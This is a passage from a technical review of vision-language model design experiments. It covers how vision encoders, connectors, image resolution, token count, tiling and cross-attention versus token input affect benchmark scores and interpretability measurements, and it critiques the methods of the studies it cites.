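| EVA-02 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Pix2Struct | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CLIP | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| SAM | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On charts and text, masking ConvNeXt lowered the score by 20 points, while retraining without it lowered the score by 6. The other encoders can evidently do much of what ConvNeXt does if the model learns to use them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a trained model might not already use them this way because networks tend to rely on whichever input they can learn from fastest and then stop learning from the others.

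Higher resolution can't be the only reason ConvNeXt is good for reading charts and text. Four of the five encoders take 1024-pixel images, but in the retrained models they scored very differently on these tasks when used alone: 66.3 for ConvNeXt, 55.4 for Pix2Struct, 52.0 for EVA-02 and 11.9 for SAM.

Wang and colleagues retrained a few models, and one trained without SAM scored only 62.1, while Eagle-X5 with SAM masked scored 64.7. They suggest that training with more encoders may help the model learn more. But Ding and colleagues' full five-encoder model scored only 62.5, and their model without SAM scored 62.2, so the released Eagle-X5 probably scores about two points higher because of differences in training or evaluation.

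Retraining is the right experiment for choosing encoders, but it is weaker evidence about how an existing model works. The connector and backbone change along with the encoders, so a retrained model may read text through a different mechanism. Performance may therefore drop only slightly after retraining even if the original model relied completely on the missing encoder. Small differences are also uncertain because Ding and colleagues trained each combination only once. For example, they recommend CLIP over EVA-02 as a partner for ConvNeXt based on scores of 62.3 and 61.8.

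### Swapping features between images

Another option is to replace an encoder's features with the ones it produces for a different image. Wu and colleagues mention a similar method for checking whether question-answering models use their images, which is to shuffle the features of one kind of input across examples. Doing this to a single encoder is activation patching at the encoder's output. Each encoder's features are then realistic on their own, but the combination is still unusual because the features come from different images.

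Choosing images carefully can keep that disagreement small. For example, a researcher could photograph the same street sign with two different words on it, then give Cambrian-1 8B the ConvNeXt features from one photograph and all the other features from the other. If the model outputs the word from ConvNeXt's photograph, ConvNeXt's features determined the answer. Masking can't show this, because a wrong answer after masking could have many causes. If the model outputs the other word, it relies on ConvNeXt less than the masking results suggest. Repeating the swap with each encoder, and in the 3B and 13B models, would test whether all three models rely on the same encoder to read text.

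## MM1 and the entanglement of resolution, token count and connector

Image resolution was a confound in most of the encoder comparisons, partly because a larger image usually also gives the language backbone more visual tokens. In MM1, McKinzie and colleagues at Apple varied resolution, token count and connector type. They concluded that resolution and token count matter most and that connector type has little effect. Idefics2 and Cambrian-1 each seem to contradict part of that conclusion.

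### MM1's connector experiment

McKinzie and colleagues started from a small base model and changed one component at a time. The base model has a 1.2-billion-parameter language backbone and a CLIP-style ViT-L encoder, which cuts a 336-pixel image into 14-pixel patches. Its connector turns the patches into 144 visual tokens. The training data are 45% captioned images, 45% web documents mixing images and text, and 10% text alone.

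They compared three connectors:

- Average pooling averages neighbouring patch vectors and then applies a linear layer.
- Attention pooling has a fixed number of learned queries, and each query produces one visual token from a weighted average of the patches.
- The C-Abstractor, which is the base model's connector, passes the grid of patches through convolutional layers that preserve local layout, then pools it to the required size.

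The images were 224 or 336 pixels wide, and the connectors produced 64 or 144 tokens. Average scores on eight captioning and question-answering benchmarks rose with resolution and token count, and none of the connectors was clearly best. McKinzie and colleagues then instruction-tuned 3B versions of the models. They describe the three connectors as very similar at 336 pixels and 144 tokens, although the C-Abstractor is ahead at the higher token count in their appendix.

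They also observed that changing the random seed for the data order could noticeably change the resulting model, so they trained nearly all their models on the same examples in the same order. As in Prismatic, this makes the comparisons fairer but gives no estimate of the noise between runs.

### Three quantities, two free choices

A square image with sides of H pixels, cut into patches of p pixels, gives (H/p)² patches. If the connector merges r patches into each visual token, the number of tokens is

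$$T=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{H}{p}\right)^2$$

LLaVA-1.5 doesn't merge patches, so r = 1 and its 336-pixel images give (336/14)² = 576 tokens. Doubling the side to 672 pixels would quadruple this to 2,304. In a model like this, changing the resolution also changes the token count unless the patch size changes too.

A connector that merges patches lets the builder choose H and T separately, but r then follows from the other two. These are the values of r in MM1's experiment:

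| Image side | Patches | r with 64 tokens | r with 144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 256 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 336 pixels | 576 | 9 | 4 |

Raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels at 64 tokens makes the image sharper, but each token then summarises nine patches instead of four. Raising the token count to 144 as well keeps r, the number of patches per token, at four, but resolution and token count then both change. No two cells differ in only one of resolution, token count and r. The connector also matters, because it determines how much detail survives the merging, and it merges more patches into each token when r is large.

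### Tiling

Most encoders were trained on small square images, so builders often split a large image into tiles. Tong and colleagues note that LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, uses 2,880 visual tokens for a 672-pixel image. That total matches four 336-pixel tiles plus a shrunken copy of the whole image, at 576 tokens each. The four tiles alone account for 2,304 tokens, as many as the formula gives for the whole image.

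MM1 uses the same layout with larger tiles and a merging connector. A 1344-pixel image becomes four 672-pixel tiles and a 672-pixel copy, with 144 tokens each, or 720 in total. Later models can use many more tokens per image, up to 8,748 for LLaVA-OneVision and 10,240 for InternVL2, according to *PACT* (2025). InternVL2 cuts an image into as many as 40 tiles.

Tiling changes more than resolution and token count. The encoder processes each tile separately, so it can't relate a patch to one in the next tile, and an object on a boundary gets cut in two. The backbone also receives most of the image twice, at two scales. The tiles reach it as one long sequence, which may obscure how they were arranged. Idefics3, the successor to Idefics2, therefore puts a text label with the row and column in front of each tile (*Building and better understanding vision-language models*, 2024).

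McKinzie and colleagues report that increasing image resolution from 336 to 1344 pixels raised the average score after instruction tuning by a relative 15%. If the 336-pixel baseline used the usual 144 tokens, the token count also rose fivefold, so the gain can't be credited to resolution alone. At 1792 pixels the average fell slightly. They suspect this is because many test images are smaller than that, so enlarging them adds artifacts but no detail.

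The effect of training the encoder also depended on resolution. At low resolution, freezing the encoder during instruction tuning was 2.2 points better than training it, but at 1344 pixels, training it was 2.9 points better. Resolution can't explain why Prismatic and Cambrian-1 disagree about CLIP, since both used 336-pixel images.

### Where the other studies disagree

Laurençon and colleagues compressed images with a Perceiver resampler, a connector with learned queries much like MM1's attention pooling. The average score on four benchmarks was 71.7 with 64 tokens and 71.2 with 128. They conclude that using more than 64 tokens brings no gain.

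In another of their comparisons, adding the resampler cut the token count from 729 to 64 and raised the average score from 51.8 to 60.3. Because the encoder and backbone were both frozen, the resampler also gave the model many more weights to train, so the gain isn't good evidence for using fewer tokens.

Their tiling results suggest the opposite. Four tiles plus the original image give 5 × 64 = 320 tokens, which helped particularly on TextVQA and on DocVQA, a document-reading benchmark. Raising the tiles and the whole image to maximum resolution then added little, with TextVQA going from 73.0 to 73.6 and DocVQA from 72.9 to 72.7. By the formula, higher-resolution tiles with the same 64 tokens also mean more patches per token, so the resampler may have lost the extra detail. Alternatively, there may have been little extra detail to find, since TextVQA images have only about a million pixels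 and four tiles of moderate size already capture most of their detail.

Cambrian-1's evidence is about connector type. Tong and colleagues took one CLIP encoder and compressed its 576 patch vectors to 36 tokens with four connectors:

| Connector | Charts and text | Vision-centric | General | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation and a small network | 28.1 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 43.8 |
| C-Abstractor | 26.1 | 44.3 | 64.4 | 42.8 |
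| LDPv2 (a lighter convolutional design) | 28.7 | 43.9 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| SVA, no attention inside the backbone | 31.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 | 44.5 |

The SVA, Cambrian-1's own connector, came first in every column. But the other three have nearly identical averages, between 44.4 and 44.8, and MM1's C-Abstractor did no better than plain interpolation. So the results agree for the kinds of connector in both studies. MM1 didn't test a connector that, like the SVA, matches queries to regions.

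The results conflict more clearly on attention pooling. It did about as well as the other connectors in MM1, but in Tong and colleagues' experiment with four encoders, the resampler did far worse on charts and text than simple joining.

### Possible reconciliations

One explanation is that connector type matters only under heavy compression. MM1 merged at most nine patches into a token, while Cambrian-1's comparison merged 16. This explanation fits the SVA's lead, but not the fact that interpolation and the C-Abstractor still scored about the same at 16 patches per token. It also doesn't explain why MM1 and Idefics2 differ on token count, because they tested almost the same range (64 to 144 tokens and 64 to 128).

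Training length better explains the different findings on connector type. Attention pooling has to learn the spatial layout of an image, while average pooling and convolution have it built in. Cambrian-1's standard recipe has about 1.9 million examples. MM1's batches contain roughly 7,000 images, so if its connector experiment used batches of that size, the connectors had processed more than 1.9 million images within 300 steps. MM1's longer training may be enough for attention pooling to catch up.

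*NVLM* (2024) reports a result that fits less well with this. A Flamingo model fine-tuned on 30,000 document-reading examples still had a training loss near 0.4 after many epochs. Without the resampler, the loss fell to zero. The paper suggests that the resampler may scramble the positions of patches. But removing it also removed the limit on how many image vectors reach the backbone, so the cause could be either the type of connector or the compression.

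Short training could also explain why Idefics2 gained nothing from 128 tokens. Its comparisons ran for only 6,000 steps, and Laurençon and colleagues suggest that more tokens might help with much longer training. Noise is another possible explanation, since the half-point difference is small enough that the true effect could be a modest gain or a modest loss.

The choice of tasks also affects these comparisons. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight VLMs on the same 1,200 questions at 12 image sizes. Its fitted lines show that going from 112 to 1344 pixels adds about 46 points on text reading and 2 on coarse perception. An average over tasks can also favour a connector that is worse at reading text. *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (2024) reports that a resampler scored higher overall than a connector with slightly milder compression, but lower on text reading.

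Still, the mix of tasks can't account for the Idefics2 result by itself. Only one of its four benchmarks, TextVQA, is mainly about reading. If the extra tokens had raised TextVQA by three points, the other three benchmarks would have had to lose a combined five points for the average to fall by half a point. The extra tokens would therefore have to hurt performance on those other tasks, at least after short training.

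When describing Idefics3, the Idefics team said that having too few visual tokens was a bottleneck for reading text. They replaced the resampler with pixel shuffle, which stacks each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one longer vector, and moved from 64 tokens per image to 169 per tile. This suggests they no longer thought 64 tokens were enough for reading text. But they also changed the backbone, data and training, so Idefics3's scores don't show whether the token count was the bottleneck.

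To settle the disagreement, one could train models with average pooling, attention pooling and the SVA, each at 36, 64, 144 and 576 tokens, using the same encoder and 336-pixel images throughout. Evaluating each model early and late in training, and scoring text reading separately, would test all three explanations. This would take 12 training runs, or 36 with three seeds per configuration.

### Sharper images with a fixed token count

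Researchers can test resolution at a fixed token count by pooling the tokens of a sharper image. *VILA* (2023) did this on TextVQA. Accuracy was 41.6% with 224-pixel images and about 46% with 336-pixel images compressed to 144 tokens, even though the 224-pixel model had more tokens (256, with 14-pixel patches). The paper's heading for this result, "Image resolution matters, not #tokens", overstates it. The 336-pixel model reached 49.8% with all 576 tokens, so compression lost almost half of the gain over the 224-pixel model. The compressed model also had a different connector.

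InternVL provides a similar test without retraining. It chooses its tile grid mainly by the shape of the image, so enlarging an image often leaves the tile count unchanged. When *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) enlarged inputs from 224 to 2048 pixels, InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70% of the questions examined, while the token count of Qwen models grew by a factor of 34 to 88. A resolution sweep on InternVL therefore mostly varies detail, while the same sweep on Qwen varies detail and token count together.

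Zhao and colleagues fitted error rates on V\* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. For the three InternVL series, backbone size and token count explained 52 to 59% of the variation in error. Replacing token count with the number of pixels that effectively reach the model raised this to between 94 and 96%.

### More tokens without more detail

The opposite test adds tokens but no detail. Zhao and colleagues ran InternVL3.5-8B with limits of between 1 and 36 tiles, on original images and on copies that they had shrunk to 224 pixels and enlarged again. The two versions gave exactly the same number of tokens at each limit. These are the V\* Bench scores:

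| Image | Fewest tokens | Most tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4 | 83.8 | 30.4 |
| Shrunk and enlarged | 46.1 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

The interaction is 23.6 points, with a 95% interval from 14.7 to 32.5. With a single tile, the model shrinks even the original image to 448 pixels, so the gain in the first row comes from both extra tokens and extra detail. The much smaller gain in the second row is closer to the effect of extra tokens alone. This is the best evidence so far that each factor's effect depends on the other, although it comes from one model.

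Li and colleagues added tokens with blank padding instead. The baseline scores in this experiment match their results for Qwen2.5-VL, which answered 44.5% of questions correctly with 224-pixel images. Padding those images to 448 pixels gave 44.8%, and padding them to 1232 pixels gave 43.4%. Upscaling them to 448 pixels with a generative super-resolution model gave 47.3%, and real 448-pixel images gave 53.2%. Super-resolution also spreads each object over more tokens, so the improvement may not come from the restored detail. Enlarging the images to 448 pixels without super-resolution would have controlled for this.

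Enlarging the relevant region of an image helps a lot, even when it adds no detail. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a VLM got wrong on a shrunken image but right when it also received a full-detail crop of the relevant region. They then replaced that crop with one enlarged from the shrunken image, which gave the model no new information about the image. With images shrunk to a seventeenth of their pixels, this fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region of the same size fixed 1 to 3%.

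Differences between the experiments probably explain why this result appears to conflict with Zhao and colleagues'. Shrinking a V\* image to 224 pixels discards about 99% of its pixels, so often there is no useful detail left to enlarge. Ge and colleagues also gave the model the correct region and included only failures that a zoom can fix.

In their InternVL3 results, small crops fill one tile of 256 tokens whether they are enlarged or pasted at their original size onto a blank background. Enlarging fixed 74% of failures and pasting fixed 21%, so the total number of tokens doesn't explain the advantage of enlarging. The two methods differ in how many tokens cover the object and how large the object appears to the encoder.

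An experiment could separate these last two by enlarging the crop, encoding it, and pooling the result back to the original number of tokens. If most of the benefit remains, it comes from the encoder. Giving the backbone its saved tokens for the region again, without running the encoder, fixed only 4 to 19% of failures at the same level of shrinking, which already hints that the encoder is the source.

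Reading text depends more on real image detail than V\* Bench does. Even at the best magnification, 27 to 35% of text failures still needed new pixels to fix, compared with 6 to 17% on V\* Bench. This fits the general pattern that low resolution hurts text reading most.

Many studies vary resolution and token count together but attribute the effect to only one of them. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) resized 1024-pixel images to between 128 and 2048 pixels and attributed the shorter, more accurate reasoning at larger sizes to the number of visual tokens. But up to 1024 pixels, larger images also contained more detail. Only the last step, to 2048 pixels, added tokens without adding detail, and the paper reports diminishing returns at very high token counts.

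### Attention share and the size of a patched region

Token count also affects the measurements that interpretability researchers compare across models. Attention share is the fraction of a token's attention that goes to the image. Suppose the prompt has N_t text tokens and N_v visual tokens, and an average visual token gets w times as much attention as an average text token. The image's share is then

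$$s=\frac{wN_v}{wN_v+N_t}$$

With 50 text tokens and w = 0.05, the share is 6% for 64 visual tokens, 37% for 576 and 74% for 2,880. A researcher comparing these models might conclude that the one with 2,880 visual tokens relies far more on the image, though w, the preference per token, is the same in all three. Li and colleagues suggest that padding may help because extra visual tokens draw more attention to the image, but didn't measure attention.

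Solving for w removes the effect of token count:

$$w=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{N_t}{N_v}$$

This correction can also mislead. If a model spreads the same total attention over four near-identical tokens instead of one, w falls to a quarter while the share stays the same. Reporting both numbers makes sense, but neither shows that the model uses what it attends to.

Activation patching has a related problem, because the same number of tokens can cover different fractions of the image in different models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has a 24 × 24 grid of tokens, with InternVL3.5-14B, which has a 16 × 16 grid with a single tile. An object that spans a quarter of the image in each direction covers 36 tokens in LLaVA and 16 in InternVL. Patching ten tokens replaces 1.7% of the image in LLaVA and 3.9% in InternVL, so a larger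 effect in InternVL might only reflect a larger patch. Matching the image region across models avoids this, as it does for attention knockout. It also helps to compare the effect with that of a random region of the same size, as Ge and colleagues did for their crops.

When an object crosses the boundary between two tokens, patching only one of them would also move only part of the object. *ResVision* (2026) describes sliding a small pattern across the boundary between two 32-pixel tokens. The first token's similarity to its original features fell from 1.00 to 0.68 by a late stage of the encoder, while the average of both tokens recovered to 0.80.

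With tiling, the same object appears in the shrunken copy and in one or more tiles. In LLaVA-NeXT's layout, an object that spans a quarter of the image in each direction covers about 36 tokens in the copy and 144 in the tiles. If an experimenter patches only the tiles and the answer doesn't change, the model may be using the copy. Patching the copy alone, the tiles alone, and then both would show which the answer depends on.

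## Idefics2 and two ways of feeding images to a language model

Most of the VLMs covered so far place visual tokens in the language backbone's input. An older design keeps the input text-only and gives the backbone extra layers that read the image. Laurençon and colleagues compared the two designs while developing Idefics2, and which one performed better depended on whether they also trained the pretrained parts.

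### Token input and cross-attention

With token input, each text token attends to the visual tokens and earlier text in one operation, using the same weights for both. Every layer also updates the visual tokens.

With cross-attention, new layers sit between or beside the existing ones. The text supplies the queries, and the image features supply the keys and values. For a text token with activation h and image features y₁ to y_N, the update is

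$$h \leftarrow h + g\cdot\mathrm{Attention}(h;\; y_1,\dots,y_N)$$

where g is a learned gate. Flamingo, the 2022 VLM that popularised this design, starts the gate at zero, so training begins from the unmodified text model. If the backbone stays frozen, closing the gate recovers the original text model exactly.

Cross-attention takes less computation for large images because the text sequence stays short. In *NVLM*'s test with 34-billion-parameter models, feeding in seven image tiles as tokens raised the sequence length from 1,024 to 2,816. Training processed 28.8 examples per second with token input and 50.6 with cross-attention.

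In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) list five differences between the designs besides where the image enters. Standard cross-attention adds weights and attention layers, separates attention to the image from attention to text, and leaves the image features unchanged from layer to layer. In their version, text can attend only to the most recent image.

### The Perceiver resampler

Idefics2 uses token input, but first compresses the image with a Perceiver resampler. Like attention pooling in MM1, the resampler has a fixed set of learned queries, here 64, that each take a weighted average of the image features. The resampler repeats this averaging over successive layers, passing the result through a small network each time. The final 64 queries become the visual tokens, so the number of tokens is the same for any image size.

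The resampler uses cross-attention internally, but using a resampler is a separate choice from adding cross-attention layers to the backbone. Flamingo does both, Idefics2 uses only the resampler, and NVLM's cross-attention model uses only the added layers.

The main complication for interpretability is that any query can draw on the whole image. A visual token in Idefics2 need not correspond to one place, so an experimenter can't patch "the tokens covering the dog" as in LLaVA-1.5. One option is to change the dog's features before the resampler and let the change pass through.

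### A comparison that reverses

Laurençon and colleagues trained both designs for the same number of steps, using Mistral 7B as the language backbone and SigLIP as the vision encoder. They first froze both pretrained parts and trained only the new ones, then repeated the comparison with low-rank adapters on the pretrained parts. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

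These are the average scores on four benchmarks, with four worked examples in each prompt:

| | Pretrained parts frozen | Low-rank adapters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 66.7 | 67.3 | 0.6 |
| Token input | 60.3 | 69.5 | 9.2 |

The interaction is

$$(69.5-60.3)-(67.3-66.7)=8.6$$

Cross-attention scored 6.4 points higher than token input with the pretrained parts frozen, but 2.2 points lower with adapters, so a study that tested only one of these setups would have missed the reversal.

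The paper's text gives the gain for token input as 12.9 points, which doesn't match the 9.2 in its table. If 12.9 were right, the interaction would be larger. Noise between runs is unlikely to explain an interaction of 8.6 points, though it could more easily explain the 2.2-point lead with adapters.

One plausible explanation is that a frozen backbone processes visual tokens with weights trained only on text, so all the adaptation must happen before the tokens enter. Cross-attention adds new weights at many depths. Adapters let the token-input design adapt throughout the backbone too, which the cross-attention design could already do.

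But the cross-attention model also had 1.3 billion more trainable parameters and used about 10% more computation at inference. (The later Idefics3 paper, *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, puts the difference in new parameters at nearly 1.8 billion.) This extra capacity could explain why cross-attention did better with frozen parts. The result with adapters is better evidence about the designs, because extra capacity can't easily explain why cross-attention did worse there. Matching the number of trainable parameters would help show whether capacity explains the result with frozen parts.

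The adapters were added to both the vision encoder and the language backbone, so the table doesn't show which of them produced the 9.2-point gain. Laurençon and colleagues say their result contradicts the Prismatic finding that training the encoder hurts, and suggest that adapters make the difference. I don't think the two results clearly conflict. In the Prismatic comparison, the language backbone was already being trained when the encoder was unfrozen, but the Idefics2 comparison started training both together, so the language backbone could account for the entire gain.

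There is also no result for full fine-tuning, because training diverged when Laurençon and colleagues unfroze all of the token-input model, even when they sharply lowered the learning rate or unfroze the parts gradually.

### Later comparisons with a trained backbone

Two later projects trained the language backbone fully under both designs. NVLM used a 72-billion-parameter backbone, and Böhle and colleagues, at the research laboratory Kyutai, used one with 2 billion. Within each pair, the vision encoder, starting backbone and training data were the same:

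| | NVLM, token input | NVLM, cross-attention | CASA, token input | CASA, cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 86.0 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| DocVQA | 92.6 | 82.9 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| TextVQA | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.7 | 66.1 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| AI2D | 85.2 | 84.2 | 64.6 | 66.2 |

Token input scores higher in nearly every case, which agrees with Idefics2's result for adapters, but the gap is often small. Böhle and colleagues' cross-attention model scored 1.5% lower on average over nine benchmarks, with the clearest losses on charts and infographics. The NVLM pair is less closely matched, because its cross-attention model had a maximum learning rate five times as high during instruction tuning.

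NVLM also suggests that cross-attention can benefit from a trained backbone much more than it did in Idefics2. Unfreezing the backbone of the 72B cross-attention model raised ChartQA from 76.2 to 82.9 and TextVQA from 76.2 to 80.2, but left VQAv2 almost unchanged. NVLM trained the backbone's full weights during instruction tuning, while Idefics2 used adapters in a short pretraining run. The 8.6-point interaction in Idefics2 may therefore be specific to its training setup. NVLM reports no token-input model with a frozen backbone, so the same interaction can't be calculated there.

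Böhle and colleagues tested one possible reason for token input's advantage. They let the backbone's feed-forward layers update the image features in a cross-attention model, as happens with token input. Scores rose from 55.7 to 58.1 on charts and documents and from 64.1 to 66.6 on reading text in photographs, but fell from 44.1 to 43.2 on general questions. Updating the image features seems to help with reading, but the experiment was small and used a frozen encoder.

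### The language backbone swap

Laurençon and colleagues rank the language backbone above the vision encoder because replacing Llama-1 with Mistral gained 5.1 points (62.5 to 67.6), while replacing CLIP with SigLIP gained 3.3. The switch to SigLIP also raised the image resolution.

Even without that confound, the ranking would depend on the size of each upgrade. Mistral scores 25 points higher than Llama-1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while SigLIP scores about 5 points higher than CLIP on ImageNet. The VLM gained 0.2 points for each point of backbone improvement on MMLU and 0.6 points for each point of encoder improvement on ImageNet. The two tests have no common scale, so neither these ratios nor the raw gains show whether the encoder or the backbone matters more. Laurençon and colleagues cite an earlier study of a model called PaLI, which found that scaling the encoder helped more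 than scaling the language model.

The backbone swap used cross-attention, although Idefics2 itself uses token input. The effect of training the pretrained parts depended heavily on the design, so the effect of replacing one might too. Checking this would require testing the two backbones under both designs.

### Attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA

These comparisons measure scores, but in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) looked for internal differences between BLIP, a small 2022 model with cross-attention, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses token input. They studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each have their own attention pattern.

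They applied activation patching to pairs of images that differ in one labelled concept, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass, and asked the model two-choice questions about the images. They inserted activations from the puppy image while the model processed the goat image, and measured how far this moved the output towards "puppy". They did the same with changes to the text. The images came from three datasets, one covering objects and actions, one covering states of objects, and one covering facial expressions.

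Heads with consistently large effects across the datasets counted as "universal", though here that covers only three tasks in one model. BLIP had three. Golovanevsky and colleagues then inspected where these heads attended:

- One attends from a word to the matching part of the image. For facial expressions, it links the emotion to the mouth.
- Another attends away from the named object, except on facial expressions, where it does something closer to the third head's job.
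- The third reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise absorb much of it.

In LLaVA, seven heads mattered for both image and text changes, and all seven had only this last role. The paper concludes that cross-attention heads, unlike LLaVA's self-attention heads, ground words in the image.

I think the evidence is too weak for this conclusion, because the procedure differed between the models. The attention maps show where the answer word attends in BLIP, but where the last token of the prompt attends in LLaVA. If a LLaVA head links the word "puppy" to the puppy in the image, it might do so only at the word itself, and these maps would miss it.

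The choice of heads also differed. For LLaVA, the paper assigns roles only to the seven heads that mattered for both kinds of change. Another twelve mattered only when the image changed, which makes them natural candidates for grounding. BLIP's object-suppressing head also mattered only when the image changed, so the same rule would have excluded it.

Patching shows that the heads affect the answer, but the evidence for their roles comes from attention maps. One could test the roles by blocking a head's attention to the object and comparing the effect with that of blocking its attention to a random region of the same size. Even if the roles are right, BLIP and LLaVA also differ in size, training data, vision encoder and language model, any of which could explain the difference.

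There is little comparable work on newer cross-attention models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes mechanistic analysis of cross-attention in text-generating VLMs as an open area. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that the same image features receive the most attention across successive cross-attention layers of Llama-3.2-Vision. These features could correspond to useful parts of the image or to uninformative patches like those seen in BLIP.

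### What connectors discard

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, examined an earlier point in the process by comparing image features before and after the connector in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their first measure asks whether similar images stay similar. For image x, take its k nearest neighbours before the connector and its k nearest neighbours after it. The overlap is

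$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

Their second measure trains a separate network to reconstruct the original features from the connector's output. A large error suggests that the connector discarded something. The table also includes a retrieval test on bird photographs, which measures how often the five nearest images include one of the same species:

| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
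|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | two-layer network | Perceiver resampler | merges four patches, then two-layer network |
| Visual tokens, from 576 patches | 576 | 64 | 144 |
| Neighbours kept, bird photographs | 40% | 39% | 8% |
| Bird retrieval, before → after | 21.8% → 17.2% | 30.8% → 25.3% | 11.7% → 26.4% |
| Reconstruction error, COCO photographs | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |

The neighbour measure captures rearrangement more than loss. Qwen2.5-VL's connector kept the fewest neighbours, yet retrieval more than doubled, so the new arrangement was better for recognising birds. LLaVA's connector changed most of the neighbours too, but a network could reconstruct its input almost perfectly. (The paper's text reports a 41.4% fall in retrieval for LLaVA, while its table gives about 21%.)

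Reconstruction comes closer to measuring loss, but the errors aren't comparable across the models because Li, Tang and colleagues used a simple three-layer network for LLaVA and a 16-layer transformer for the other two. When they tried a smaller transformer on LLaVA, the error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237, even though the connector was unchanged.

Qwen2.5-VL's figure is especially doubtful, because its average error was 1.069 on all five datasets. The features were normalised, so a network that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1 if each dimension had unit variance. The reconstruction network may have failed to learn. The paper acknowledges that its method can't separate a lossy connector from a poor reconstruction network.

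Comparisons within one model are more informative. Idefics2's captions scored 40.8 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest reconstruction error and 66.1 on the quarter with the lowest. LLaVA's captions scored 74.0 and 87.0. On photographs with marked answer regions, LLaVA tended to be less accurate when the error was high inside the region, while Idefics2 tended to be less accurate when the error was high anywhere in the image. But a cluttered image may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, so these correlations don't establish that the connector caused the mistakes.

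### Matched models for the same tests

The three models in *Lost in Embeddings* have different encoders, backbones and training data as well as different connectors. Isolating the connector would take models that share everything else. Böhle and colleagues trained such a set, using either full token input or a Q-Former, a compressor with learned queries much like the Perceiver resampler:

| Visual tokens | Charts and documents | Text in photographs | General questions |
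|---|---|---|---|
| 1,156, no Q-Former | 74.2 | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| 128, Q-Former | 62.7 | 70.8 | 57.8 |
| 32, Q-Former | 56.0 | 67.0 | 56.9 |

Applying one type of reconstruction network to all three would show whether the missing detail matches the lost performance. The first two rows differ in both connector type and token count, so it would be useful to add a simple pooling connector with 128 tokens. The encoder should also stay frozen, because Böhle and colleagues trained its last four blocks.

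A suitable pair for the NOTICE question is already public. Kyutai's *CASA Helium1 VL 2B* uses cross-attention, and its model card lists a token-input partner, Helium1-VL-2B, trained in the same setting. An experimenter could patch both models at the answer word and at the last token, then apply the same blocking test to every head with a large effect. Böhle and colleagues initialised the cross-attention layers from the backbone's self-attention layers, so the new heads have natural counterparts for comparison.

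If grounding heads appeared only in the cross-attention model, the next model to test would be Kyutai's *CASA Helium1 VL 2B Shared*, whose cross-attention reuses the self-attention weights. Finding the heads there too would suggest that they don't depend on separate weights. Either result would need checking on models trained from other random seeds.

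## Whether conclusions from small experiments hold at larger scale

Kyutai's matched models have 2-billion-parameter backbones, and the four design studies from 2024 compared models with backbones of 1.2 to 13 billion parameters. Some open VLMs have 72 billion parameters or more. An effect measured in a small model might grow, shrink or reverse in a large one, and which of these happens depends partly on what "large" means.

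### Four kinds of scale

A VLM can have a larger language backbone, a larger vision encoder, more training data or longer training. More data and longer training often come together, but a second pass through the same examples lengthens training without adding data. The four studies made their comparisons at these scales:

| | Language backbone | Vision encoders | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 7B, 13B | 0.3B to 0.4B each | 665,000 examples, one to three passes |
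| Cambrian-1 | 7B | under 1B each | 737,000 examples, with one test at 5 million |
| MM1 | 1.2B, or 2.9B for encoders | 0.3B to 3B | 200,000 steps for the data comparisons |
| Idefics2 | 7B | 0.4B to 5B | 6,000 steps |

MM1 made the largest jump from its comparisons to its final models. McKinzie and colleagues chose a design using the small backbones, then trained models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 400 billion tokens. Searching for a good learning rate at 30B would have cost too much, so they found the best rates for models with 9 million to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted a line in log space:

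$$\eta = \exp(-0.4214\ln N - 0.5535)$$

For a model with N = 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters, the fit in MM1 gives a learning rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, an extrapolation to a model 25 times as large as any in the fit. MM1 also carried its design choices over to 30B without repeating the comparisons at that size. The 30B model's strong results show that the recipe works at that scale, but a different connector might have worked as well or better.

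The finished models' scores hint at which results should carry over to larger scale. As model size increased from 3B to 7B to 30B, the TextVQA score rose only from 71.9 to 72.8 to 73.5, while the score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, rose from 33.9 to 37.0 to 44.7. If a larger backbone barely helps with reading text, the limit probably lies in the image features or the training data, and there is a fair chance that an encoder's advantage at reading will persist when the backbone size changes.

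### CLIP and DINOv2 with seven times the data

Tong and colleagues tested whether more instruction data would help DINOv2 catch up with CLIP. They trained VLMs with each encoder on 737,000 and on 5 million examples, and report that the gap narrows when the encoder is trainable. Their tables give a more mixed picture. These are CLIP's leads in points:

| | 0.7M examples, encoder trained | 5M examples, encoder trained | 5M examples, encoder frozen |
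|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Knowledge | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
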